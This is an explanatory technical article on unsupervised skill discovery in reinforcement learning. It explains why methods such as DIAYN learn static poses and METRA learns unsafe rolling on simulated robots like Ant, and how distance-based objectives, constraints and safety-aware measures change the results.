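# Why unsupervised skill discovery learns simple and unsafe behaviours, and how it can be redirected

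## Learning skills without a reward

Unsupervised skill discovery is a branch of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to control a robot by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Normally an engineer designs that reward for one task, such as running forwards, and keeps adjusting it until the robot behaves as intended. In skill discovery, the program is given no task and trains one controller to perform many different behaviours, or skills, using a reward that the learning method computes. People find uses for the skills afterwards. The main advantage is that this saves engineering labour, according to *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), a review that also cites a real four-legged robot that learned to move around and handle objects in this way.

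The learned behaviours are often disappointing. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot called Ant with DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), an earlier method that rewards skills for being identifiable from the states they visit. Ant took up various postures but stayed in place. In *Do's and Don'ts*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained another four-legged robot, Quadruped, with METRA, which rewards skills for travelling far in different directions. Quadruped crossed the floor, mostly by rolling.

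Simple and unsafe behaviours have different causes. DIAYN can learn simple skills because it rewards a recognisable pose as much as a run. METRA rewards distance whatever the gait, so the movements it learns can be unsafe.

Some researchers don't consider rolling a failure. *Constrained Ensemble Exploration for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2024) criticises earlier methods for static, "yoga-style" skills, and lists rolling and somersaults among the interesting behaviours its own method produced. That is reasonable in a simulator, where a somersault does no damage. Kim and colleagues are concerned with real robots, and point out that rolling on the ground or flipping upside down can damage them.

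### States, policies and the skill vector

A state, s, describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment. It may be a list of joint angles, velocities and positions, or a camera image. An action, a, is a set of motor commands. The policy is the rule (in practice a neural network) that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of the robot from a starting state for a set number of steps.

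Reinforcement learning usually combines these into a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) uses a version without a reward, M = (S, A, μ, p). S is the set of states, A the set of actions, μ the distribution of starting states, and p the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

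To get many behaviours out of one network, skill discovery adds an input, the skill vector z. The program draws z from a fixed distribution p(z), called the prior, before each episode and holds it constant to the end. The policy then becomes π(a|s,z), a skill-conditioned policy. For an episode τ, made up of states s₀, s₁, … and actions a₀, a₁, …, the joint probability is

p(τ, z) = p(z) · p(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ, z) · p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ).

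Training can change only the policy in that product, while the prior and the physics stay fixed. The formula doesn't give z a meaning, so before training, two different vectors produce much the same twitching. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025) describes the field's goal as establishing an association between z and the resulting behaviour. The reward creates this association, so the skills learned depend on which reward is used.

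The skill vector can be continuous or discrete. For METRA, Park and colleagues drew two numbers from a standard normal distribution for Ant and four for Quadruped, then rescaled the vector to length one, so each Ant skill is a point on a circle. For HalfCheetah, a simpler robot, they used 16 separate labels.

"Without a reward" means without a task reward, and researchers differ over what else they allow. *Constrained Skill Discovery* (2024) trained a quadruped on an intrinsic reward (one that the method computes itself) and external regularisation rewards. Park and colleagues were stricter with METRA and ruled out even early termination, the common practice of ending an episode when something goes wrong. With early termination, a robot that falls over loses all the reward it could still have earned in that episode. Without it, the robot can keep earning reward while lying on its back.

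### One round of training

On Ant, for example, METRA draws a skill vector, runs the policy for a 200-step episode, and repeats this with new vectors until it has eight episodes. This gives 1,600 transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken, the next state and the skill vector in use. The transitions go into a replay buffer, which holds the most recent million. METRA then updates its networks 50 times, each time using 256 transitions picked at random from the buffer, and starts again.

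The intrinsic reward enters at the adjustment stage, when a second network, which learns alongside the policy, scores each sampled transition. In a mutual-information method such as DIAYN, the score reflects how well that network can predict z from the state. In a distance-maximising method such as METRA, it reflects how far the step moved the robot in the direction z specifies. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) still describes mutual information as the typical choice. Because the scoring network keeps changing, a stored transition's score can be higher or lower in a later round than when the robot produced it.

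The last step is to train the policy to increase these scores. Most papers do this with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. It trains one network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from an action in a given state, and another, the actor, to choose actions with high estimates while keeping some randomness. The algorithm can learn from old transitions as well as new ones, which is why the replay buffer is useful.

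The learning algorithm is standard, so it is unlikely to be the cause when the skills turn out badly. Park and colleagues implemented METRA, DIAYN and three other skill discovery methods on the same codebase, and the behaviours still differed greatly. The main difference between the methods was the reward.

### The robots, and why walking is rare

The same few simulated bodies turn up in paper after paper. The settings below are those that Park and colleagues used for METRA.

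| Body | Form | What the policy receives | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Flat two-legged runner that moves along a line | 18 numbers | 200 |
| Ant | Torso with four legs | 29 numbers | 200 |
| Quadruped | Four-legged robot | 64 × 64 colour image | 400 |
| Humanoid | Human-shaped figure on two legs | 64 × 64 colour image | 400 |
| Kitchen | Robot arm among kitchen fittings | 64 × 64 colour image | 50 |

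When the policy sees only images, the floor has a colour gradient that lets the network work out the robot's position. Inputs vary between papers. Kim and colleagues gave the policy the robot's state instead of camera images in the experiment where Quadruped learned to roll.

The number of joints is a large part of the difficulty. Gymnasium's *Ant*, a widely used version of the robot, has eight hinges according to its documentation, and the policy must apply a torque to each one at every step so that the four legs work together. Early in training, those torques are close to random. As a crude illustration, if a stride needed only the correct sign of torque at every hinge for ten steps in a row, random choice would get one step right once in 256 attempts and all ten about once in 10²⁴. Real gaits tolerate far more error than this, and learning is not blind search, but holding a pose or falling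 over still takes far less coordination than a stride.

Running takes a while to learn even with a proper task reward. To produce example videos, Kim and colleagues trained expert policies on the true reward for more than two million steps. Without a task reward, rewarding novelty does not solve the problem. Park and colleagues tested several pure exploration methods, which reward the robot for reaching unfamiliar states or for transitions that are hard to predict, and got mostly chaotic movement. These methods failed to explore the floor fully even with Ant and HalfCheetah. Their explanation is that the combinations of joint angles and positions are practically endless, so a robot can keep finding new leg positions without getting anywhere. The methods were compared on equal computing time, so the results show that pure exploration is slow, but not whether it would eventually work.

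### Putting skills to use

The usual way to reuse skills is to freeze the skill-conditioned policy and train a second policy on top of it. This higher-level controller receives the state and some information about the task, and its only action is to choose the skill z. In the METRA experiments, it chose a new skill every 25 steps for Ant and HalfCheetah and every 50 for Quadruped and Humanoid, while the frozen policy chose the agent's actions at each step. One task gives Ant a series of four random goals and a reward of 2.5 for each one it reaches.

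The arrangement makes learning easier because the controller chooses among a few competent movements instead of setting eight torques. However, the controller also inherits any flaws in the skills. It can combine the frozen skills but can't change them, so if the only fast skill is a roll, the robot will roll to its goals, and a reward given only for arriving won't discourage this.

Reaching a goal sometimes requires no second policy. METRA's second network is a latent map φ, a learned function that places each state at a point in a small vector space. To send the robot from its current state s to a goal g, the program subtracts φ(s) from φ(g), scales the result to length one and uses it as the skill z. Park and colleagues recomputed z at every step for the walking robots, but in Kitchen they found that choosing it once at the start worked better. With DIAYN, the program can similarly give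 the goal state to the guessing network and use the skill it guesses.

Skills can also help while the robot is still learning a task. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* uses skill discovery to help a robot explore as it learns agile movement, and tries this with DIAYN and METRA.

### Three measures and their blind spots

State coverage is the most common measure. The evaluator divides the floor into one-unit squares (for HalfCheetah, a line into segments), runs a sample of skills, and counts the squares that at least one skill entered. In Kitchen, the evaluator counts how many of six tasks, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle, are completed. The METRA and *Do's and Don'ts* experiments both sample 48 skills, but Park and colleagues counted over 200 trajectories in 2022, so the raw numbers can't be compared directly across papers.

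Coverage measures only position. A metre covered by rolling scores the same as a metre covered by running, and a fall doesn't lower the score unless it stops the robot from going further. Gait can affect coverage indirectly. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, upright running covered more ground than METRA's rolling, but they could not have identified the rolling robot from its coverage alone. The measure also undercounts variety. In one run, the 2022 method found 16 skills for Ant, of which five were locomotion, six rotation, three poses and two flips. Most of these add almost nothing to coverage.

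Kim and colleagues introduced safe state coverage to account for hazards. They labelled the left side of the floor hazardous and the right side safe, then scored +1 for safe states and −1 for hazardous ones. This is an improvement, but the sum can be badly misleading, as some results in *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) show. The COLLIE method steers skills with a small number of good and bad labels. The figures are averages over five training runs with Ant, which had to head north, avoid a hole or stay within a range.

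| Measure and task | DIAYN | METRA | COLLIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state coverage, North | −4.2 | −1,425.8 | 1,333.2 |
| Safe state coverage, Hole | 4.2 | 1,179.0 | 1,149.2 |
| Zero-shot task reward, North, average skill | −2,833.1 | −1,897.5 | 1,054.3 |
| Zero-shot task reward, North, best skill | 215.1 | 1,249.3 | 1,460.4 |
| Zero-shot task reward, Range, average skill | 210.1 | −1,149.3 | −913.5 |
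| Zero-shot task reward, Range, best skill | 244.7 | 265.3 | 673.6 |

On the North task, DIAYN beats METRA by more than 1,400 points because it hardly moves. It scores −4.2 there and 4.2 on the Hole task, which suggests that its robot touched about four squares in each case and that all of them counted as hazardous on North. On the Hole task, METRA has no information about the hole but scores slightly above COLLIE, though the gap is well within the variation between runs. METRA scores this well because the safe ground it covers outweighs any hazardous ground it enters. If the hole were a real pit, the penalty for driving into it should be larger than one square's worth.

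Luan and colleagues therefore also report a safe state ratio, the share of visited squares that are safe. This removes the effect of distance travelled, but a robot that never leaves one safe square gets a perfect ratio, so the ratio needs to be reported with a coverage figure.

Zero-shot task reward is the score of finished skills on a task reward that was not used to train them. It can register the form of a movement if the chosen reward does. A reward for running upright will separate a run from a roll, but a reward for forward speed may not. The score also depends heavily on whether the evaluator reports the average skill or the best one. On North, METRA's average skill scores very low, but its best skill is close to COLLIE's. The best score is relevant if a controller will pick the skill, and the average is relevant if an arbitrary skill will be run on a real robot. The average can also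 be misleading. On Range, DIAYN's near-motionless skills have the highest average in the table simply because they never leave the permitted area.

Comparisons are also harder to interpret when the method under test has had guidance. For their running experiment, Kim and colleagues made the example videos with experts trained on the true task reward, then scored the learned skills on running. The policy never received that reward directly, but the videos gave it a good deal of information about the reward, which METRA, the main point of comparison, did not have.

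## Why skills that only need to be distinguishable end up as poses

DIAYN belongs to a family of methods that maximise mutual information, a quantity from information theory that measures how much one variable reveals about another. For states S and skills Z, it is

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S).

H(Z) is the entropy of the skill, which measures how uncertain an observer is, before looking at the robot, about which skill is running. H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen a state. With 16 equally likely skills, H(Z) is log 16, or about 2.77 in natural logarithms. If the observer can identify the skill from any state, H(Z|S) is zero and the mutual information reaches its maximum of 2.77. The mutual information is zero if the states provide no information about the skill.

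Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(S) − H(S|Z), the variety of states across all skills minus the variety within each skill. Several methods start from this form instead.

### From mutual information to a reward

Computing H(Z|S) requires p(z|s), the true probability of each skill given a state, which nobody knows for a robot. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, replaced it with q(z|s), the estimate from DIAYN's skill-guessing network, which is called the discriminator. This gives a lower bound:

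I(S;Z) ≥ E[log q(z|s)] − E[log p(z)],

where E is the average over skills and the states they visit. The gap between the two sides is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the guesses, a measure of mismatch that is never negative. Training the discriminator narrows the gap, and training the policy raises the bound. At each step, the policy receives

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z).

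With 16 skills, this reward is zero in a step when the discriminator does no better than chance, 2.67 when it gives the right skill a probability of 90%, and 2.77, the maximum, when that probability is 100%. Once the robot's skills are recognisable, it can therefore gain almost no more reward by changing them.

DADS (Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills) is the version that predicts the next state. *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (Sharma, Gu and colleagues, 2019) trains a network q(s'|s,z) to do this from the current state and the skill. A transition earns a high reward if it is likely under the skill in use and unlikely under other skills drawn at random, so the policy has to be predictable as well as distinctive. Sharma and colleagues found that this discouraged HalfCheetah from flipping, because the landing is hard to predict, and that Ant rarely turned over. Rewarding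 predictability does not discourage standing still, however, because that is also very predictable.

### Why a small difference is enough

One pair of equally likely skills might hold a knee joint 0.01 radian apart, about half a degree, while another such pair ends 10 metres apart. If the discriminator reads the states without noise, it can identify the skill every time in both cases. H(Z) is log 2 and H(Z|S) is zero, so both pairs have a mutual information of log 2, about 0.69, and the agent gets no extra reward for travelling the 10 metres.

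With noise, two poses must be some minimum distance apart to be distinguished reliably, but that distance is small. If the joint reading has random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 radian, the best possible guess about which pose in the first pair produced a reading is wrong 31% of the time. Moving the two poses 0.1 radian apart, or about six degrees, cuts the error rate to about three in ten million. Moving them further apart makes them almost no easier to distinguish.

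Mutual information doesn't change under any invertible transformation of the states. If f is invertible, s can be recovered from f(s), so p(z|f(s)) = p(z|s) and I(f(S);Z) = I(S;Z). Multiplying every position by a thousand, for example, doesn't change the score. In the METRA paper, Park and colleagues trace this to the definition of mutual information as a KL divergence, D(p(s,z) ‖ p(s)p(z)), which compares probabilities and doesn't take into account the distance between states.

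Because skills only need to be distinguishable, the objective has infinitely many best solutions. Park and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper that training settles on whichever solution is easiest to reach. For a robot with eight joints to coordinate, that solution is usually a set of poses.

In 2018, Eysenbach and colleagues warned that a slight difference in states makes two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse. They added an entropy bonus for random actions, because a skill that acts randomly should have to stay far from the others to remain recognisable. The argument works on a grid of squares, where they proved that two skills that each roam over half of the grid come close to the best possible score, with a shortfall that shrinks as the grid grows. It probably doesn't carry over well to a legged robot, where random torques mostly make the legs shake and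 a slightly more exaggerated pose is enough to stay recognisable.

The same methods also explore badly when there is no body to coordinate, so poses can't be the whole explanation. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) tested simplified versions of DIAYN and DADS in two-dimensional mazes, where the agent controls its position directly. In a maze with narrow passages, most skills stayed in the first room and reached no further than a policy with random weights.

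Their explanation is that both methods estimate probabilities with networks fitted to states the policy has already visited. Assuming perfect estimates and N discrete skills, Campos and colleagues showed that the reward is up to log N in a familiar state but zero in a new one, since nothing yet links the new state to a particular skill. An agent that enters a new room therefore receives less reward. This fault is separate from scale invariance. A better estimate of the state distribution could repair it, but moving ten metres would still earn no more reward than moving half a degree.

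### Splitting the objective into direction and length

The 2022 paper by Park and colleagues also takes the objective apart for continuous skills. They start from Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), an older method whose discriminator guesses the skill from the first and last states of an episode. They model the guess as a normal distribution with unit variance, centred on the displacement

Δ = φ(s_T) − φ(s₀),

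where φ is a latent map and s_T is the last state. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of the correct skill is minus half the squared distance between z and Δ, which expands to

−½‖z − Δ‖² = Δᵀz − ½‖Δ‖² − ½‖z‖².

The term Δᵀz is large when the displacement points in the direction of the skill vector. The term −½‖Δ‖² penalises long displacements. The last term depends only on the prior, so training can't affect it.

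If the skill vector has length 1, a displacement of length c in the same direction scores c − c²/2, leaving out the constant. The score is 0.5 at length 1, zero at length 2 and −40 at length 10. The robot therefore does best when its displacement matches the skill vector exactly, and it loses reward by going farther.

The penalty applies to length in the latent space rather than physical distance. Since φ is learned, it can map both a long walk and a half-degree bend of the knee to a latent length of one. The objective therefore allows walking but doesn't reward it more than the knee bend. The LSD method in the same paper starts by dropping the penalty, and so needs a limit on φ to stop latent lengths from growing without movement.

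When Park and colleagues limited φ but kept DIAYN's reward, Ant didn't learn large movements. This fits the decomposition, because skill vectors drawn from their two-dimensional prior have an average length of only about 1.25, and the reward doesn't encourage the robot to go beyond that.

### What happened on Ant

For their main comparison, Park and colleagues trained Ant for two million episodes per method and repeated each experiment eight times. The skills were two-dimensional vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution. When DADS was given the full state and no hints about position, it learned static postures, as DIAYN did. Increasing the skill vector to five dimensions made no difference, so the postures are unlikely to result from too small a skill space, at least at this scale.

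They also measured how far each robot's final state was from its initial state, after rescaling the state variables so that large units didn't dominate. On both Ant and HalfCheetah, robots trained with DIAYN or DADS changed less over an episode than robots following a random policy. Training seems to have removed movement, presumably because a skill is easier to identify when the robot stays still. If the methods had merely failed to discover walking, the robots should have moved about as much as the random ones. Some of the drop may only mean that the robots stopped flailing, since the measure covers the whole state and not just position.

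Results on a hurdle task support the same conclusion. Park and colleagues trained a controller to jump over hurdles using discrete HalfCheetah skills, taken after 500,000 episodes of skill training and again after two million. With DIAYN and DADS, the controller did worse using the skills that had been trained for longer.

These findings appear to conflict with the original papers. Eysenbach and colleagues reported that DIAYN taught Ant to jump and to walk in many curved paths, though never in a straight line, and taught HalfCheetah to run forwards and backwards. They used discrete skills, whereas the 2022 posture results come from continuous ones, and the training settings also differed. A 2019 comparison is closer to the 2022 result. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* reports that skills trained to reach the most distant goals possible travelled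 further than DIAYN's, though it notes that measuring distance travelled suits its own method.

The rules for ending an episode may account for some of the disagreement. In *CIC*, Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran DIAYN on two versions of Hopper, a one-legged robot. In the Gym version, an episode ends when the robot loses its balance. In the DeepMind Control version, every episode lasts 1,000 steps. DIAYN did well on the hopping task only in Gym, where a robot that received a reward of 1 at every step did even better. In the DeepMind Control version, both scored close to zero.

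DIAYN's reward is positive whenever the discriminator beats chance, so an agent that falls and ends the episode early loses reward it could have collected. Part of DIAYN's early success on Hopper therefore came from the environment's termination rule, which acted as a hidden task signal. This explanation is less convincing for Ant, which can stand on four legs without going anywhere.

### Restricting what the networks see

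The simplest repair is to show the discriminator only the robot's x-y position. Changing the pose then earns almost no reward, so the skills have to differ in where they take the robot. Eysenbach and colleagues proposed this in the original DIAYN paper, where showing the discriminator only Ant's centre of mass improved results on a navigation task. Sharma and colleagues found that DIAYN needed the restriction to learn competitive navigation skills.

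The restriction changes which differences count but still doesn't reward distance. Two skills that reliably stop a centimetre apart have the same mutual information as two that stop ten metres apart. In practice the stopping points have to spread out somewhat, probably because swaying and random actions make the robot's position vary and many skills have to fit in the same area.

Even with the restriction, DIAYN's skills were erratic. When Sharma and colleagues ran each Ant skill several times, a single DIAYN skill could end up in widely scattered places. A higher-level controller couldn't combine these skills to reach goals, but the same kind of controller succeeded with the much more consistent DADS skills.

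Another fix is to hide x-y position from the policy. Without that input, a policy tends to repeat the same movement everywhere, so a step forward is more likely to become a walk. Sharma and colleagues generally did this with DADS, and their Ant travelled across the floor even without the x-y restriction, though less consistently. In the 2022 experiments, the plain DADS that held poses had position among its inputs, which may explain why the two papers report different results for DADS.

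Park and colleagues tested DIAYN and DADS with both changes. The robots did move, but not as far as with LSD, which used neither change. They found another weakness in a toy experiment with a single moving point, where they trained the modified DIAYN on 10-step episodes and then gave it 100 steps to reach a random goal, using the discriminator to choose the skill.

| Largest goal distance along each axis | Goals reached by DIAYN with both changes |
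|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 80% |
| 40 | 35% |
| 80 | 15% |

The discriminator had learned to associate skills with places near the start. For distant goals, it produced skill vectors far longer than those common in training. Park and colleagues suspect that these vectors led to unpredictable behaviour.

Both repairs also depend on an engineer knowing in advance that position is what matters. If the discriminator receives only x-y coordinates, the robot gets no reward for turning on the spot or rearing up. If the robot receives only camera images, the engineer has no position coordinates to select or remove. Hiding position can also make the policy less safe, because it can't learn to avoid a hole at a fixed place on the floor unless some other input reveals the hole.

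### Adding exploration bonuses

Other researchers kept the full state and added an incentive to explore. They wrote the objective as H(S) − H(S|Z) and directly increased H(S), the variety of states.

Explore, Discover and Learn (EDL), proposed by Campos and colleagues, learns skills in three stages. An exploration policy first gathers states from as much of the environment as possible. A network then divides those states among the skills. Finally, the skill-conditioned policy learns to reach the states assigned to each skill, under a reward that no longer changes during training. Because EDL fixes the set of states before learning the skills, it has no built-in preference for familiar states. An engineer can also choose the set. In one maze, Campos and colleagues supplied states only from the right-hand side, and all the skills went there.

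EDL covered mazes in which the simplified DIAYN and DADS had failed, but its results depend on its first stage, exploration. In the maze with narrow passages, the exploration policy also failed, and Campos and colleagues had to supply the states from an oracle with access to the whole maze. They did not test EDL on legged robots. When Park and colleagues later ran EDL's exploration stage on Ant and Humanoid, it covered less ground than LSD's skills.

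APS (Active Pretraining with Successor Features; Liu and Abbeel, 2021) explores and learns skills at the same time. It rewards the agent for reaching states far from their nearest neighbours in a learned feature space, and adds a term that ties the features to the skill vector. After a short period of training with each game's own reward, it improved on the same learning algorithm without pretraining by 106% across 26 Atari games. On Ant, however, Park and colleagues found that APS didn't learn to travel far. It probably has the same problem as pure exploration methods, since new leg positions also count as novel.

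Laskin and colleagues, who introduced CIC (Contrastive Intrinsic Control), blame the way earlier methods estimate mutual information, not the objective itself. They argue that a small skill space can't represent many behaviours, and that the usual estimate doesn't push the robot to produce them. CIC learns to match each transition with the skill that produced it, and worked best with 64-dimensional skills. The test on Ant used five-dimensional skills, so it doesn't rule out an advantage at 64 dimensions.

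On a benchmark of 12 tasks for a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a robot arm, CIC scored 79% higher than APS and 18% higher than the best other exploration method. Its quadruped learned to turn itself upright and walk, in fixed-length episodes where DIAYN had struggled. But Laskin and colleagues settled on rewarding the variety of transitions, and used mutual information only to learn the features in which that variety is measured. CIC's results are therefore weak evidence that mutual information works as a reward. The benchmark scores were also taken after 100,000 steps of practice with the task reward, so they measure how well the robot adapts, not how far its unsupervised skills travel.

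## Rewarding the distance a skill travels

Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution p(s,z), which describes how often each state and skill occur together, and the product p(s)p(z), which describes how often they would occur together if the skill had no effect on the state. Distance-maximising methods compare the same two distributions with a measure that accounts for the distance between states.

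### The Wasserstein dependency measure

The replacement for the KL divergence is the 1-Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand, this distance is the least work that turns one heap into the other, where work means the amount of sand multiplied by how far it moves. In symbols,

W(p, q) = min over γ of E[d(x, y)],

where d is a chosen distance between points and γ is a transport plan, which specifies how much sand goes from each point x in the first heap to each point y in the second. Pulling two heaps further apart increases the work even if nobody could have confused them in the first place.

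Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, defined the measure that skill discovery later borrowed:

I_W(S;Z) = W(p(s,z), p(s)p(z)).

Like mutual information, it can detect any kind of dependence between two variables. *Measures of Dependence based on Wasserstein distances* (2025) gives this property as a reason such measures are widely used in statistics and machine learning.

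Ozair and colleagues, who were training networks to represent images, had two objections to mutual information as a training objective. The first was that the number of samples needed for a reliable lower bound grows exponentially with the mutual information. This hardly matters for skill discovery, since 16 skills have a mutual information of at most log 16, for which about 16 samples are enough. The second was that a network can satisfy the objective by picking up one small difference between images and ignoring everything else. This applies directly to skill discovery, where a robot can satisfy the objective by bending a knee.

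The measure requires choosing a distance d. Ozair and colleagues treat this choice as a way to encode prior beliefs about the task, and they used Euclidean distance in all their experiments.

### From the measure to a reward

Finding the optimal transport plan is intractable in general, so METRA (Park et al.) derives a usable reward from the measure in a few steps, most of which involve a tradeoff.

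They begin with Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which is exact. It replaces the search for the cheapest plan with a search for the best score function f:

I_W(S;Z) = sup over ‖f‖_L ≤ 1 of E_p(s,z)[f(s,z)] − E_p(s)p(z)[f(s,z)].

The function f should score a state highly when it appears with the skill that produced it, and poorly when it appears with a random skill. The Lipschitz constraint ‖f‖_L ≤ 1 limits the change in f between any two inputs to the distance between them. Without it, multiplying f by a million would multiply the result by a million. A program could already train a robot with this formula, but it would have to draw extra random skills for every transition and average their scores, which takes a lot of computation.

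To avoid that problem, Park and colleagues factor the score into f(s,z) = φ(s)ᵀψ(z), where φ is the latent map and ψ is a similar map for skills. They prove that such products can approximate any continuous score function if the latent space has enough dimensions. With the two dimensions they used for Ant, the factored form restricts which scores f can represent. They also constrain φ and ψ separately, which is easier than constraining f but, as they note, not equivalent.

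The separate constraints can remove a limit on the incentive to travel. Suppose two equally likely skills, labelled −1 and +1, stop at positions −a and +a. Turning the joint distribution into the product of its marginals means moving half of the probability, either by changing its position (a distance of 2a) or by changing its label (a distance of 2). If both changes are weighted equally per unit, the true Wasserstein distance equals a until a reaches 1, then stays at 1 because changing the label is now the shorter move. The factored score with φ(s) = s and ψ(z) = z equals a however large a becomes. The unlimited incentive to travel therefore comes from the simplification, or from choosing a distance that places different skills very far apart. Park and colleagues give a distance of that kind in a footnote.

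Their next simplification is to consider only the last state, s_T, so the objective no longer depends on how the robot got there. They then write the last state's latent position as a sum of steps:

φ(s_T) = φ(s₀) + Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)).

This sum telescopes, so the intermediate positions cancel. The starting position also drops out, because the program draws the skill independently of where the robot starts. The robot can now receive a reward at every step instead of one score at the end.

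Finally, they set ψ(z) = z. This removes a network, but it means that the objective considers only movement in a straight line through the latent space, which they accept may limit variety. The result is

I_W(S_T;Z) ≈ sup over ‖φ‖_L ≤ 1 of E[Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ))ᵀ(z − z̄)],

where z̄ is the average skill vector. If the prior has an average of zero, the reward for moving from s to s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz, subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ d(x, y) for all states x and y.

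Training alternates between updating φ and the policy to increase this quantity. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) still presents the objective in the same steps.

LSD (Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery) arrived at this reward in 2022, before this derivation, by dropping the mutual-information objective's penalty on long displacements. The METRA paper later showed that LSD's objective matches the simplified Wasserstein measure when d is Euclidean distance.

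Some researchers don't think the Wasserstein distance is needed to explain the results. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that METRA trains φ on something close to a lower bound on mutual information, and trains the policy on such a bound plus an exploration term. They built a simpler method on this reading, and it performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks. They also point out that METRA enforces its constraint only on average over transitions, so the mathematical guarantee is looser in practice. Their account still fits the decomposition behind LSD, since they too attribute the wider exploration to removing a term that discouraged it.

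### What ten metres earns

For example, suppose the state is a position along a line and the skill is z = +1. The constraint limits the slope of φ to 1, so φ(s) = s gives the largest reward. Moving 0.01 metres then gives a reward of 0.01, and moving 10 metres gives a reward of 10, which is a thousand times as much. A mutual-information objective would reward the two equally. Without the constraint, a steeper φ could also give the small movement a reward of 10.

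If the robot covers the ten metres in 200 equal steps, it earns 0.05 per step, and it loses 0.05 for each step backwards. Swinging a leg forwards and back earns almost nothing. (The total isn't exactly zero, because the learning algorithm gives later rewards slightly less weight.) The reward therefore measures displacement, so a robot that walks a full circle earns about as much as one that stays still.

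With two coordinates, only the part of the displacement along z counts. If φ reproduces the floor plan and z has length 1, moving ten metres in the direction of z earns 10, while moving ten metres at 60 degrees to it earns 5. Each skill earns the most by going straight in its own direction, so the skills spread out.

### How LSD enforces the constraint

LSD uses the Euclidean distance between state vectors, so its constraint is ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖. It enforces this with spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weight matrix by the matrix's largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The whole network then can't stretch distances, as long as the activation functions between the layers don't either.

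This method is simple but conservative. A stack of layers that each stay within the limit often shrinks distances, so some movements may count for too little under φ. Ozair and colleagues, who used a different technique, cautioned that Lipschitz constraints substantially reduce what networks with ordinary ReLU activations can represent.

LSD otherwise has the same components and settings as DIAYN, with φ replacing the discriminator. To test which changes mattered, Park and colleagues trained Ant with many variants of the reward. They varied the formula that compares φ with z, replaced the difference φ(s′) − φ(s) with φ of a single state, and switched spectral normalisation on and off. Coverage fell drastically whenever the inner product, the difference or the constraint was missing.

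### Why discrete skills need zero-centred vectors

Continuous skill vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution average zero, so z̄ disappears. Discrete skills, however, are usually encoded as one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the position of the chosen skill and 0 everywhere else. With N skills, these vectors average 1/N in every position, so z̄ remains.

This allows a shortcut. With two skills, encoded as (1, 0) and (0, 1), the robot can walk ten metres to the right under both, while φ maps each metre to a latent step of (0.71, 0.71). That step has length 1, so it satisfies the constraint, and each skill earns about 7.1. Walking in opposite directions could earn each skill 10, but the robot would have to learn two movements instead of one. Park and colleagues warn that the skills can therefore collapse into a single behaviour that ignores z.

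The solution is to put 1 in the position of the chosen skill and −1/(N − 1) in all the others. With two skills, the vectors become (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These sum to zero, so the rewards cancel if both skills do the same thing. If the skills go ten metres in opposite directions, each can earn about 14.1. This was a practical fix in 2022. The later derivation explains why it was needed, since the objective contains z − z̄ and one-hot vectors leave out the subtraction.

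Discrete skills are also more varied. Sixteen zero-centred vectors span 15 dimensions and the floor has only two, so training pushes φ to use other parts of the state. On Ant, some skills depended strongly on the robot's orientation, and these made it rotate. Humanoid learned to move in several directions, at several speeds and with different gaits.

This variety was useful for some tasks. A controller using LSD's discrete skills beat controllers using DIAYN's or DADS's at turning Ant to a given angle. On the HalfCheetah hurdle course, longer skill training made LSD's skills more useful, whereas it had made DIAYN's and DADS's less useful.

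### Results on Ant and Humanoid

Park and colleagues tested LSD in the same way as DIAYN and DADS, with two-dimensional continuous skills, eight runs per robot and coverage counted over 200 trajectories. LSD's skills took Ant far from its starting point in nearly every direction, and Humanoid learned to walk or run consistently in various directions. On both robots, LSD covered more ground than every method it was compared with, including the versions of DIAYN and DADS helped by the x-y restriction.

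These skills are locomotion, so the complaint that robots merely stand and pose does not apply to them. The result is also unlikely to be an artefact of the coverage measure, because the robots' final states differed from their initial states by more than with DIAYN or DADS when compared across the whole normalised state vector.

On both robots, the learned map φ mainly tracked the x-y coordinates, so the reward came mainly from changes in position. On Ant, φ had almost no correlation with the leg joint angles, because the legs must swing back and forth to keep the robot moving and so contribute little net displacement. Giving Ant three, four or five skill dimensions still produced mostly locomotion, with several skills moving in the same direction.

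In the Humanoid runs, most of the methods, including LSD, received a small bonus at each step for staying alive, although Park and colleagues found that its size made little difference. The METRA paper also associates the 2022 work with early termination. Either could favour staying upright, so the Humanoid runs are weaker evidence than the Ant runs about what the distance reward does by itself.

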